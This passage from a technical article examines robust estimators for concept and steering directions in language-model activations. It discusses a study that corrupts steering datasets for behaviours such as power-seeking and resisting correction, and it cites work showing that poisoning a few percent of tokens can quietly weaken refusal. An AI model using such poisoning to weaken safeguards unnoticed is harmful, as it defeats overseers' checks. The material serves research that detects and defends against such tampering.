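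Rotating the data or scaling all coordinates equally changes the geometric median in the same way, but stretching a single axis may not. For the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), the geometric median is the third point. If we stretch the second axis tenfold, the third point moves to (0, 5) but the geometric median moves only to about (0, 0.58). Standardising the coordinates first can therefore change the result, even after converting back to the original units.

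We can work out how far a group of outliers moves the geometric median in many dimensions. Suppose a class's ordinary prompts all lie at about distance $R$ from their centre, in directions spread evenly over many dimensions. A share $\varepsilon$ of the prompts then moves infinitely far away in one direction. If the estimate shifts by $s$, the pulls balance when

$$(1-\varepsilon)\frac{s}{\sqrt{R^2+s^2}} = \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\varepsilon R}{\sqrt{1-2\varepsilon}}$$

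The shift becomes infinite only at $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the breakdown point. For small $\varepsilon$, it is about $\varepsilon R$, as far as the same prompts would move the mean if they were at the ordinary distance $R$. So the geometric median gives a very distant prompt about as much influence as a typical one.

That limit can still be large compared with the difference between the classes. In the earlier example, nine of 450 positives shared an offset ten times as long as the distance between the class averages, which turned the difference of means by 11 degrees. If ordinary prompts lie five times the distance between the class averages from their own class centre, the geometric median turns by about 5 degrees. With the same spread, placing 16% of the positives as harmfully as possible shifts the median by the length of the class difference, which can cancel that difference. A breakdown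 point of one half therefore keeps the estimated centre finite without guaranteeing a useful direction.

### Median of means

Median of means splits the prompts into $k$ blocks, averages each block, and takes a median of the $k$ averages. With one block it is the mean, and with one prompt per block it is an ordinary median. Minsker and Strawn use the geometric median in the last step, so rotating the data rotates the result in the same way, as long as the blocks stay the same. A coordinate-wise median doesn't have this property.

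Outliers can move the estimate arbitrarily far only if they reach at least half of the blocks. With 450 prompts in ten blocks, five outliers in different blocks are enough, or about 1% of the data. The method therefore protects well against outliers confined to a few blocks, but poorly against outliers spread throughout the dataset.

Five prompts are too few for this estimator. If we split the toy data into blocks of two, two and one, the resulting direction is 0 to 27 degrees off, depending on which pairs share a block. On a realistic dataset, repeating the calculation with several random splits would show how much the direction depends on the split.

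The block size sets a trade-off. Averages of larger blocks are more symmetric, so their median lies closer to the true mean, but larger blocks also leave fewer averages to outvote a bad one. For several broad classes of continuous distributions, Minsker and Strawn prove that, once there are enough blocks, the error is at most

$$C\left(\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{n}} + \sqrt{\lVert\Sigma\rVert}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\right)$$

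with probability at least $1-e^{-\sqrt{k}}$. Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is their total variance, $\lVert\Sigma\rVert$ is the variance along the most variable direction, and $C$ is a constant. The number of dimensions does not appear separately. If a few directions hold most of the variance, thousands of additional coordinates with little variance barely increase the bound.

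### Trimming and reweighting whole prompts

We can also trim whole prompts rather than individual coordinates, by discarding those farthest from the centre and averaging the rest. Among the toy positives, the fifth prompt is farthest from the mean (2, 2), and removing it changes the mean to (2, 0). The negatives have no outlier, but trimming one of them anyway removes either (0, 1) or (0, −1), which leaves a final error of 7 degrees. Trimming the paired differences instead leaves no error.

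The centre from which we measure distance should be robust. Suppose that eight prompts have the value 0 in some coordinate, one has 900 and one has 100. The mean is 100, so removing the two prompts farthest from it removes the 900 and one of the zeros but keeps the 100. Multiplying the 900 and the 100 by the same factor, however large, doesn't change which prompts are removed, so these two prompts can move the trimmed mean without limit. In this example, we can prevent this by removing one prompt at a time and recomputing the mean, or by measuring distance from a median.

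The Lee–Valiant estimator, named after a 2022 paper by Jasper Lee and Paul Valiant, reduces the weight of distant points instead of simply removing them. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, implement it in four steps:

1. Estimate a preliminary centre $\mu'$ from half of the prompts, by default with median of means over ten blocks.
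2. Measure every prompt's distance from $\mu'$ and set aside the farthest share $\tau$.
3. Add up the displacements from $\mu'$ of the remaining prompts that were not used in the first step.
4. Divide the total by the number of all prompts and add the result to $\mu'$.

Because the sum is divided by the full count, any prompt left out of it counts as if it sat exactly at $\mu'$, so an error in the preliminary centre partly remains. The toy example has too few pairs to split in half, so we can use the mean (2, 2) of the paired differences as the preliminary centre, leave out the fifth pair, and include the other four. The result is (2, 0.4), or 11 degrees off. Anderson and Phillips also tried a simpler version that averages the remaining prompts and leaves the preliminary centre out of the answer, which performed slightly better in their experiments. On steering data, Anderson and colleagues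 found the Lee–Valiant approach the most consistently effective of the robust estimators they tried.

The table compares the estimators. The last two columns give the error on the toy data when we estimate the class centres separately and when we use the paired differences.

| Estimator | Breakdown point | Rotates with the data? | Error from class centres | Error from paired differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
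| Mean | 0 | Yes | 45° | 45° |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1/2 | No | 0° | 0° |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | $\tau$ | No | 9° | 0° |
| Geometric median | 1/2 | Yes | 0° | 0° |
| Median of means, $k$ blocks | About $k/(2n)$ | If the final median does | 0–27° | 0° |
| Whole-prompt trimming | Share trimmed, with a robust centre | If the centre does | 7° | 0° |
| Lee–Valiant | At most the share set aside, and limited by the preliminary centre | If the centre does | 6° or 17° | 11° |

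### When the outlier is the behaviour

Now suppose that the second axis records deception by omission instead of prompt format. Four of the positives are outright lies, and the fifth, at (2, 10), also leaves out something important. Both medians are still (2, 0), so they ignore the only evidence of omission in the dataset.

Medians and trimmed means have a drawback when we use the direction as a probe. A new response that misleads purely by omission might have the activation (0, 10). It scores 0 on the median direction, the same as an honest response at the origin. It scores 3.3 on the trimmed mean (2, 1/3) and 20 on the ordinary mean (2, 2). A plain lie at (2, 0) scores 4 on all three directions. Omission clearly stands out only on the ordinary mean, even though that direction looked bad when we interpreted it earlier.

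A median also responds abruptly to how common a behaviour is. If two of the five positives had the value 10 on the omission axis, the median there would be 0 or 1, depending on which prompt changed, but if three did, it would be 10. The mean grows in proportion to the number of such prompts. A small change in the mix of examples could therefore change the median completely while barely affecting the mean.

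Distributed machine learning has a similar problem, because a server must combine updates from many computers when some may be faulty. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, call an aggregation rule robust if its distance from the average of the honest updates is at most

$$\frac{\kappa}{G}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{G}}\lVert v_i-\bar v_{\mathcal{G}}\rVert$$

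where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of $G$ honest computers, $\bar v_{\mathcal{G}}$ is the average of their updates, and $\kappa$ measures the quality of the rule. Coordinate-wise and geometric medians both satisfy this definition. The permitted error grows with the disagreement among the *honest* contributors, and their training guarantee has an error floor that more training steps do not remove.

If all five toy positives are honest examples, their average distance from the mean is 3.2, and the median lies 2 away from the mean. A rule with $\kappa = 0.625$ could make that error and still satisfy the definition. A guarantee of robustness is therefore weakest for datasets whose genuine examples of a behaviour vary the most.

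### Different targets, even with unlimited data

The sample median and sample mean can converge to different values, so the median is not simply a safer way to estimate the mean. Liu and Roberts (2026) make this point about noisy measurements in *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization*. As the number of measurements grows, the sample mean approaches the population mean, the sample median approaches the population median, and a trimmed mean that always drops the same share of measurements approaches a population trimmed mean.

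Suppose 80% of deceptive prompts have the value 0 on some axis and 20% have the value 10. Even with unlimited prompts, the mean is 2 and the median is 0. Trimming 10% from each end before averaging gives 1.25, and trimming 20% from each end gives 0.

The right target depends on what the 20% are. Liu and Roberts consider the case in which more than half of the measurements equal the true value and the rest are failures of unknown size. The probability that the sample median exactly equals the true value then approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of measurements grows, while the accuracy bounds for the mean and for median of means still depend on how large the failed values are. But if the quantity of interest is an average over everything that happens, replacing the mean with a median changes the quantity being estimated. A direction intended to cover the whole range of deceptive behaviour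 seems closer to this second case.

For the geometric median, we can write down the source of the gap. If $\mu$ is the population mean, $m$ the geometric median and $X$ a random activation, then setting the average pull to zero gives

$$m-\mu = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(X,\; 1/\lVert X-m\rVert\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[1/\lVert X-m\rVert\right]}$$

The mean and the geometric median are equal when a prompt's position is uncorrelated with its inverse distance from the median, so they differ when distant prompts tend to lie on one side.

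Schwank and Drton (2025), in *On the distance between mean and geometric median in high dimensions*, use an equivalent identity to show that the gap can shrink as dimensions are added. They assume that each coordinate depends only on a fixed number of neighbouring coordinates. One coordinate then says little about the total distance, and the gap between the centres is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. To leading order, the gap in coordinate $i$ is

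$$m_i-\mu_i \approx -\frac{1}{2\bar\sigma^2 d}\sum_{j}\mathbb{E}\left[(X_i-\mu_i)(X_j-\mu_j)^2\right]$$

where the sum runs over coordinate $i$ and the neighbours on which it may depend, and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance. The term with $j=i$ measures skewness, so a long upper tail pulls the geometric median below the mean, as in one dimension.

Activations can easily violate the assumption, because a minority behaviour or a badly formatted prompt changes many coordinates at once and so makes them depend on each other. Schwank and Drton note that the geometric median is robust to this kind of corruption, where whole observations are bad, but not always to corruption of individual entries. If 2% of the entries in a 4,096-dimensional dataset were bad at random, the average prompt would have about 82 bad entries and almost no prompt would be clean, but a coordinate-wise median would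 still have 98% good values in each coordinate.

### More dimensions than prompts

Concept datasets often have only a few hundred prompts, while each activation has several thousand coordinates. All the estimators above can still be computed, but the theory behind the strongest modern ones assumes more samples than coordinates. For data resembling a Gaussian, Anderson and colleagues note that the guarantees require on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates and an error of 0.1 standard deviations, that is roughly 410,000 samples, ignoring constants.

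Anderson and Phillips tested the estimators with much less data, mostly 500 points in 500 dimensions. On clean Gaussian data, no estimator noticeably beat the mean, and the coordinate-wise median and median of means were slightly worse. Some loss of accuracy is expected with medians. In one dimension, the median of Gaussian data needs about 57% more samples to be as accurate as the mean. The geometric median largely avoids this loss in high dimensions. Schwank and Drton cite a 1983 result that its variance there approaches that of the mean when the data spread equally in every direction.

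The researchers then replaced 10% of the points with a tight cluster at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the true mean, which is also the typical distance of a clean point. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and the simplified Lee–Valiant estimator all did considerably worse than the best methods, and at high contamination they seemed to do worse even than the mean. The earlier balance of pulls explains this for the geometric median. Limiting the pull of distant points doesn't help when the outliers are no farther away than clean points. By that calculation, the cluster shifts the geometric median about 5% farther than it shifts the mean.

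Trimming by distance can make things even worse. The cluster pulls the mean towards itself, so in 500 dimensions the outliers are about 21.3 units from the mean and the clean points about 22.5. Trimming therefore removes clean points first. However, this can't be the whole explanation, because when Anderson and Phillips increased the standard deviation of the clean data to five and moved the cluster out to match, the simplified Lee–Valiant estimator almost equalled the average of the clean points.

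The methods that coped best with the cluster look at directions as well as distances. Eigenvalue filtering finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is higher than clean data should show, it removes the points farthest along that direction and repeats. Quantum entropy scoring follows the same plan but scores each point using many directions at once. Both initially failed badly with few samples because their threshold ignored chance variation. For clean data with a true variance of 1 in every direction, the largest variance in the sample is about

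$$\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2$$

This is 4 when dimensions and samples are equal in number, whereas the original threshold for 10% contamination was 1.69. The filters therefore treated clean data as corrupted and continued deleting points until few remained. With 450 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives about 16. Anderson and Phillips raised the threshold accordingly, and on a simple corrupted Gaussian dataset the errors changed as follows:

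| Estimator (500 points, 500 dimensions) | Original threshold | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue filtering | 13.49 | 1.07 |
| Quantum entropy scoring | 20.81 | 1.04 |
| Mean, for comparison | 2.47 | 2.47 |

The corrected filters nearly matched the average of the clean points alone. But this test used a known covariance with equal variance in every direction, which real activations don't have.

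Anderson and Phillips also ran a test on language-model embeddings, which is closer to finding a concept direction. They recorded the vector for the word "field" in four models: MiniLM, T5, BERT and ALBERT. The word meant a piece of land in 400 sentences and an area of study in another 400. They estimated the average "land" vector while replacing up to 45% of the "land" sentences with "study" ones. With an added rule to stop it from deleting too much data, quantum entropy scoring almost matched the average of the "land" vectors alone in all four models. The simplified Lee–Valiant estimator did similarly well except on MiniLM, and median of means always beat the mean by a clear margin. Eigenvalue filtering failed badly even with its corrected threshold.

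Swapping the two meanings, so that "study" became the target and "land" the contamination, gave nearly identical results. Both are valid meanings of "field", and the estimators succeeded by recovering whichever was in the majority. For someone who wanted a vector for "field" in general, the same result would have been a failure.

On an artificial dataset with three equally common clusters of legitimate points, eigenvalue filtering and two other advanced methods became less accurate as contamination increased. Anderson and Phillips suggest that these methods may have removed an entire legitimate cluster. Median of means, which relies less on the data being Gaussian, was less affected. Anderson and Phillips also tried deleting the most extreme points in one direction before estimation. No method recovered the accuracy of the full dataset, and none did better than the mean. Changing the estimator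 will not recover a rare behaviour that is missing from the prompts.

### How far apart the mean and geometric median are in practice

The most direct measurements on real networks come from work on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few learned features. Subtracting a typical activation from each input helps to train them. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares the mean and the geometric median as that typical activation in 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes.

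The mean and the geometric median agreed closely in 15 of the models. In the other four, a small share of tokens with extreme activations made the mean between 1.7 and 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. In three of these four, the tokens also changed the mean's direction, and the cosine between the two centres was between 0.29 and 0.72 (angles of about 73 to 44 degrees). The coordinate-wise median and trimmed means gave essentially the same results as the geometric median.

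The difference had practical consequences. The researchers counted dead features, which never activate on any input, before training began. For each affected model they reported the layer where the two centres led to the most different results:

| Model | No centring | Mean subtracted | Geometric median subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
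| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four models, subtracting the mean was worse than subtracting nothing. Simon and colleagues describe the geometric median as "affine-equivariant", which would mean that stretching the data along one axis also changes the median's coordinates by the same stretch. The three-point example above shows that this is false, but the error doesn't affect their measurements.

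The two DINOv3 models process images, and the two ModernBERT models are text encoders, which represent text but don't generate it. None of the text generators in the comparison, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, was affected. The researchers also measured the centre of all activations, whereas a concept direction is the difference between two centres. Much of the distortion could cancel when one centre is subtracted from the other. If both classes contain the same share $p$ of extreme tokens with the same average activation, those tokens multiply the difference of means by $1-p$ but don't change its direction.

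The cancellation fails if extreme tokens are more common in one class. Suppose they are 100 times as far from ordinary activations as the two class averages are from each other. If they make up 2% of the tokens in one class and 1% in the other, they add a component about as long as the concept difference. If that component is perpendicular to the concept difference, it turns the difference of means by about 45 degrees.

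## Experiments that corrupt the training pairs

Estimators are hard to judge on naturally unusual prompts because nobody knows which direction they should find. Anderson and colleagues instead started with datasets whose directions steer models well and corrupted a known share of the pairs, so they could compare each estimate with the direction from the clean pairs.

### The datasets and the score

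The researchers used three open-weight chat models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). They took six behaviours from Anthropic's evaluation datasets: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive, and resisting correction. For the last, they reversed the usual corrigibility dataset, because the models were already so corrigible that steering could hardly make them more so.

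Each dataset has 1,000 multiple-choice contrast pairs, with 800 used to compute the direction and 200 to test it. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, gives an example from the coordination dataset in which an AI is asked whether it would lock out another company's developers to stop them from limiting that company's AI. Answering "yes" shows the behaviour, and the datasets assign the two answers to the letters A and B at random.

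The main score uses logits, the raw values a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The score is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the answer that doesn't, averaged over the test questions. On any one question, raising this difference by 1 multiplies the odds of the behaviour by about 2.7.

They tuned the steering coefficient on the clean vector, choosing the largest value at which the score was still rising, and used that same coefficient for every corrupted vector. A corrupted vector that points in the right direction but is shorter therefore scores worse, even though a larger coefficient would compensate for its length.

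### What corruption should do to the difference of means

Suppose we replace a randomly chosen share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs. If $d$ is the clean difference of means and $c$ is the average difference within the replacement pairs, the new difference of means is

$$v = (1-\varepsilon)\,d + \varepsilon\,c$$

Anderson and colleagues tried three kinds of replacement. For random corruption, they used sentences generated one character at a time and matched in length to the training data. Both classes receive the same kind of gibberish, so $c$ is close to zero and $v \approx (1-\varepsilon)d$. For mislabelling, they swapped the two members of a pair, which gives $c = -d$ and $v = (1-2\varepsilon)d$. For coordinated corruption, they inserted pairs from another behaviour with its own difference of means $d'$, so $v = (1-\varepsilon)d + \varepsilon d'$.

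Random text and swapped labels therefore mainly shorten the vector, whereas another behaviour's pairs can also turn it. If $\theta$ is the angle between $d$ and $d'$, and $r$ is the length of $d'$ divided by the length of $d$, the vector turns by an angle $\varphi$ with

$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\varepsilon r\sin\theta}{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon r\cos\theta}$$

In Llama, the coordination direction had a cosine of −0.67 with incorrigibility and 0.80 with power-seeking. The table uses these cosines and assumes all clean vectors have equal length. "Strength" is the component of $v$ along the clean direction, divided by the clean vector's length.

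| Share corrupted | Random text: strength | Swapped labels: strength | Incorrigibility pairs: strength and turn | Power-seeking pairs: strength and turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83, 5° | 0.98, 4° |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67, 13° | 0.96, 7° |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50, 24° | 0.94, 11° |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33, 42° | 0.92, 15° |

When 30% of the training pairs come from incorrigibility, an opposing behaviour, the coordination vector turns by 24 degrees and loses half its strength. The clean vector has a component of −0.67 along the incorrigibility direction, which should make the model more corrigible. This component is −0.17 at 30% corruption and becomes positive only when corruption just exceeds 40%. Below that level, the corrupted vector should score higher on incorrigibility than the clean one mostly because it opposes incorrigibility less.

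Whatever the other behaviour is, the direction can turn by at most $\arcsin\left(\varepsilon r/(1-\varepsilon)\right)$, as long as the quantity in brackets is at most 1. For vectors of equal length, this maximum is about 14 degrees at 20% corruption and 25 degrees at 30%. An attacker who can make $d'$ much longer than $d$ can turn the direction much further with the same number of pairs.

The result for random text depends on both classes having the same share of it. If only the positives contained gibberish, the difference of means would gain a component pointing from the genuine positives towards the gibberish, and nothing would cancel it. An uneven mix of topics can have a similar effect. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately skewed the topics in their training data. A mean-based vector then reached a cosine of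 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46%.

### What the researchers measured

The measured geometry mostly agrees with these formulas. Random text shortened the vector but left its cosine with the clean direction almost unchanged. Swapped labels shortened it much more and also barely turned it. Pairs from another behaviour changed its length and turned it towards that behaviour.

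Steering mostly withstood corruption of 10 to 20% of the pairs. Random text had little effect even at higher levels, but swapping the labels on more than 20% of the pairs clearly weakened steering for most behaviours. This is roughly what we would expect from the table, where every vector at 20% corruption keeps at least 60% of its strength and turns by no more than 13 degrees.

Anderson and colleagues separately tested the effect of the angle alone. They added a cluster of artificial activations, making up 30% of the data, in a random direction and moved it far enough away to turn the steering vector by a chosen angle. Steering worsened as the angle grew, but the results varied widely across three runs, and some turned vectors steered better than the clean one. The researchers conclude that a cone of directions around the clean vector can steer effectively.

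For the third kind of corruption, the experiments covered every combination of a main behaviour and an injected one. When the two pointed in opposite directions, the injected pairs weakened the main behaviour and usually raised the score for the injected one. On Mistral and OLMo, however, injecting incorrigibility pairs into the coordination data weakened coordination without raising the incorrigibility score.

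When the two behaviours were similar, the changes were smaller and less consistent, and the injected pairs sometimes improved steering towards the main behaviour. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a mixture of related concepts may generalise better. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) offers some independent support. It compares vectors across seven similar datasets, and for six of them the vector with the highest directional accuracy came from a different dataset. But one of those vectors had a cosine of −0.42 with the target dataset's own vector, so similarity between the concepts can't fully explain the result.

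Steering with vectors from corrupted data had little effect on general ability, measured with 100 multiple-choice questions from TinyMMLU. This limits the harm from accidental errors but makes deliberate tampering harder to notice, because a user who checks only the intended behaviour and general ability may see nothing wrong. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Crisostomi, Minut and Masi) reports that replacing 4–6% of the tokens in a steering dataset can produce a vector that weakens refusal while still steering as intended on harmless prompts.

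### Which robust estimators helped

The Lee–Valiant estimator, which gives less weight to prompts far from a preliminary centre, usually helped. When the corruption was random text, its vector steered as well as the clean vector up to 30% corruption. When the corruption was swapped labels, its vector came close to the clean result except at 40% corruption. The estimator also removed most of the effect of opposing behaviours, and it made almost no difference on clean data.

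For swapped labels, the Lee–Valiant vector improved on the ordinary corrupted mean because it was considerably longer, while its angle was about the same. Retuning the coefficient could have much the same effect. At 30% swapped labels, for example, multiplying the coefficient by 2.5 restores the original strength. Ogasawara and colleagues have since proposed a tuning procedure that should do this automatically by finding the range of coefficients over which steering works and rescaling it to run from −1 to 1.

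Tuning the coefficient this way can work even if the tuning data also contain swapped labels. Swapping a question's labels reverses the sign of its logit difference, so swapping a random share $\varepsilon$ of the questions multiplies the average score at every coefficient by $1-2\varepsilon$. This lowers the peak but leaves it at the same coefficient. Retuning cannot correct an error in the vector's direction, so Lee–Valiant's success against opposing behaviours is its more valuable result.

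Median of means, quantum entropy scoring and coordinate-wise pruning all did consistently worse than Lee–Valiant, and most gave almost the same results as the difference of means computed on the corrupted data.

We would expect this result for median of means when the bad prompts are scattered at random. If they make up 10% of the data, each of ten blocks of 80 prompts contains about eight bad ones, so the block averages and their median all have roughly the same bias. It is therefore surprising that median of means clearly beat the mean on the earlier "field" sentences. This may be because the unwanted sentences there were concentrated in a few blocks.

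Entropy scoring removes prompts only when the variance in some direction exceeds a threshold, and it often found no outliers. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to non-Gaussian data and too few prompts for the number of coordinates. The threshold is about 13 times the average variance for 800 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, using Anderson and Phillips's allowance for chance variation, so even a fairly large group of bad prompts might not raise the variance enough to be detected.

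Lee–Valiant also requires choosing what share of prompts to set aside. In most of their experiments, Anderson and Phillips set this to the true share of contamination, which someone with a real dataset wouldn't know. A high setting made the simplified version significantly less accurate on clean Gaussian data.

### Why Lee–Valiant can fail on similar behaviours

When the researchers injected power-seeking pairs into the wealth-seeking data, the Lee–Valiant estimator gave a direction closer to power-seeking than the ordinary difference of means did. They concluded that the estimator had wrongly treated the genuine wealth-seeking examples as outliers.

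We can work out when this should happen. Within one class, let $R_w$ and $R_p$ be the typical distances of wealth-seeking and power-seeking prompts from their own group's centre, and let $t$ be the distance between the two centres. If power-seeking prompts make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class, the average squared distances from the overall mean are

$$R_w^2+\varepsilon^2t^2 \quad\text{for wealth-seeking,}\qquad R_p^2+(1-\varepsilon)^2t^2 \quad\text{for power-seeking.}$$

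The injected prompts are therefore closer to the mean on average if

$$R_w^2-R_p^2 > (1-2\varepsilon)\,t^2$$

Even a small difference in spread can lead a distance-based rule to reduce the weight of the genuine examples first. This will tend to happen if 30% of the prompts concern power, they vary 2% less than the genuine wealth-seeking prompts, and the two centres are less than 0.31 $R_w$ apart, even though the genuine examples are the majority. Opposing behaviours would be safer if their prompts also lie farther apart within each class, but the cosine between two difference vectors does not guarantee this.

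Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, give a formula for the effect of an imperfect filter on a class average. They use it to study the selection of examples that were probably in a model's training data, but it applies here as well. If a filter keeps a share $a$ of the genuine prompts and a share $b$ of the injected ones, without changing either group's average, the injected share becomes

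$$\varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon b}{(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon b}$$

A filter helps only if it keeps a larger share of the genuine prompts than of the injected ones. If 30% of the prompts are injected, a filter that keeps 90% of the genuine prompts and 20% of the injected ones reduces the injected share to about 9%. A filter that keeps 60% of the genuine prompts and 95% of the injected ones raises it to about 40%. When the directions for the two behaviours have a cosine similarity of 0.80, that rise increases the angle between the estimated direction and the uncontaminated one from 11 to about 15 degrees.

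The damage to the main behaviour may be small in such cases, because the two directions are very similar. Ogasawara and colleagues report an even higher cosine of 0.87 between coordination and power-seeking, in experiments mostly on Llama 2 7B Chat. The example question about locking out another company's developers could plausibly belong to either dataset. The power-seeking pairs are not contamination if the researcher wants a direction that covers every way of acquiring resources.

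### Robust averages of classes or of differences

Anderson and colleagues computed their robust estimates in two ways. In the first, they found a robust centre for each class and subtracted one from the other. In the second, they subtracted within each pair and then found a robust centre of the differences. The second method gave no consistent improvement and typically removed less of the outliers' effect.

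This is somewhat surprising, since subtracting within a pair cancels the content of the question and leaves less irrelevant variation. But that content can help identify a pair that doesn't belong. Suppose the second axis of the toy example records the topic of the question, and the genuine pairs have positives at (2, 0) and negatives at (0, 0). A pair from another dataset has its positive at (−1, 10) and its negative at (0, 10). Both prompts are easy to spot because each is at least 10 units from the genuine prompts in its class. Their difference, however, is (−1, 0), only 3 units from the genuine difference of (2, 0), and ordinary variation could easily hide a gap that small.

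The same reasoning applies to random text. Gibberish may lie far from ordinary questions, but subtracting one piece of gibberish from another removes most of that distance. Swapped labels differ because a swapped pair has the same topic as the other pairs. Its difference is $-d$ instead of $d$, so it lies $2d$ from the genuine differences, while each swapped prompt lies only $d$ from the genuine prompts with the same label. Subtracting first might therefore work better against swapped labels than against pairs from another behaviour. The study's main comparison of the two methods used incorrigibility pairs injected into the coordination data, where subtracting first should be at a disadvantage.

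An estimator that handles the classes separately may remove more of the foreign prompts from one class than from the other, in which case their topic no longer cancels in the final subtraction. In the toy example, removing the foreign positive but keeping the foreign negative would give the direction a topic component that the ordinary difference of means doesn't have.

### Ten times as many pairs

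Robust estimators might have performed poorly only because 800 pairs are too few for activations with thousands of coordinates. Anderson and colleagues therefore repeated part of the study with datasets expanded to 8,268 examples each, using 8,068 to compute the direction and 200 to test it. They tried swapping labels and injecting power-seeking pairs into the incorrigibility data. The results varied less from run to run, but corruption still weakened steering, and the Lee–Valiant estimator still removed only part of that effect.

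We would expect this from the formulas for the difference of means, which depend on the share of corrupted pairs and not on their number. More data reduce random error but leave the bias. For robust estimators, the theory depends on what the outliers look like. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, explain that if the outliers can be anything, no estimator can guarantee an error much smaller than the contamination rate (in standard deviations), even with unlimited data. Two Gaussians with slightly different means can look identical once each has suitable outliers, so we cannot tell from the data which mean is correct.

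The situation is better if each outlier comes from a Gaussian with the same known covariance as the clean data but a different centre. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for this case that reaches any desired accuracy, as long as most points are clean. Pairs from another behaviour are closer to this kind of contamination than to arbitrary outliers. But the number of samples the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the inverse square of the permitted error, and real activations are not Gaussian with a known covariance.

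### Swapped labels in probes

Swapped labels should do less harm to a probe than to a steering vector. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, $(1-2\varepsilon)d$ ranks prompts in the same order as $d$. A threshold halfway between the class averages also stays the same, because the averages shift towards each other by equal amounts.

Swapping pairs makes the estimated direction more sensitive to noise, because the difference between the classes shrinks while the random variation stays about the same. With a share $\varepsilon$ swapped, $n$ pairs estimate the direction roughly as well as $(1-2\varepsilon)^2 n$ clean pairs. With 30% swapped, 800 pairs are equivalent to about 128 clean ones, which may be enough for a behaviour with a strong signal but not for a subtle one. All of this assumes that the errors are random. If annotators consistently mislabel one kind of deception, the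 average difference within the swapped pairs is no longer $-d$, and the estimated direction changes.

In the closest published experiment on probes, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) flipped up to half of the training labels on 113 classification tasks and tested the probes on clean labels. They compared logistic regression on a model's activations with logistic regression on features from a sparse autoencoder, but didn't include the difference of means. The autoencoder features gave no meaningful advantage at any level of label noise.

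### How far the multiple-choice results extend

Braun notes that researchers can easily make multiple-choice pairs symmetrical and use them to measure the size of a steering effect. If researchers read the activation at the answer letter, each class contains one cluster of prompts ending in A and another ending in B. Randomly assigning the letters makes the clusters about equal in size, so the letter's effect nearly cancels in the difference of means. With 800 pairs, about 3.5% of the difference between the letters typically remains.

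A robust estimator could disturb this balance by giving less weight to one of the clusters. Several of these estimators also assume roughly Gaussian data, and two distinct clusters are far from Gaussian. Some of the estimators might therefore do better on free-form responses than they did here, although those responses would be irregular in other ways, such as varying in length.

The clean pairs may also be flawed. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face*, a page by one of the study's co-authors, describes a test of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of true and false answers. Without seeing the questions, a classifier using only six surface features, including length, negation and hedging, separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.715. If the six behaviour datasets have similar flaws, the "clean" direction includes some of these surface features, and an estimator scores better for recovering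 them.

The researchers also chose behaviours that steer well and took all six from the same family of datasets, so the injected pairs had the same format as the genuine ones. As a partial check on the scoring, they removed the answer choices from some test questions and had a language model rate the free-form replies from 0 to 10. These ratings correlated with the logit scores but were noisier.

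## Principal components of activations and of paired differences

The estimators described so far all look for a typical activation or a typical difference. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for variation instead. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe it as finding new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. A concept direction usually comes from the first of these alone, which is the unit vector $w$ that maximises

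$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w^\top(x_i-\bar x)\right)^2$$

where each $x_i$ is an activation or a paired difference. The solution is the eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and here its eigenvalue is the variance along that direction.

The formula contains no labels, so PCA returns the concept direction only if the concept is the largest source of variation in the data. That depends on what the $x_i$ are and whether we subtract their mean.

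### Four procedures with one name

Write $\bar d$ for the average of the paired differences $d_i$, and $C$ for their covariance. Writing each difference as $\bar d + (d_i - \bar d)$ and expanding gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i d_i^\top = \bar d\,\bar d^\top + C$$

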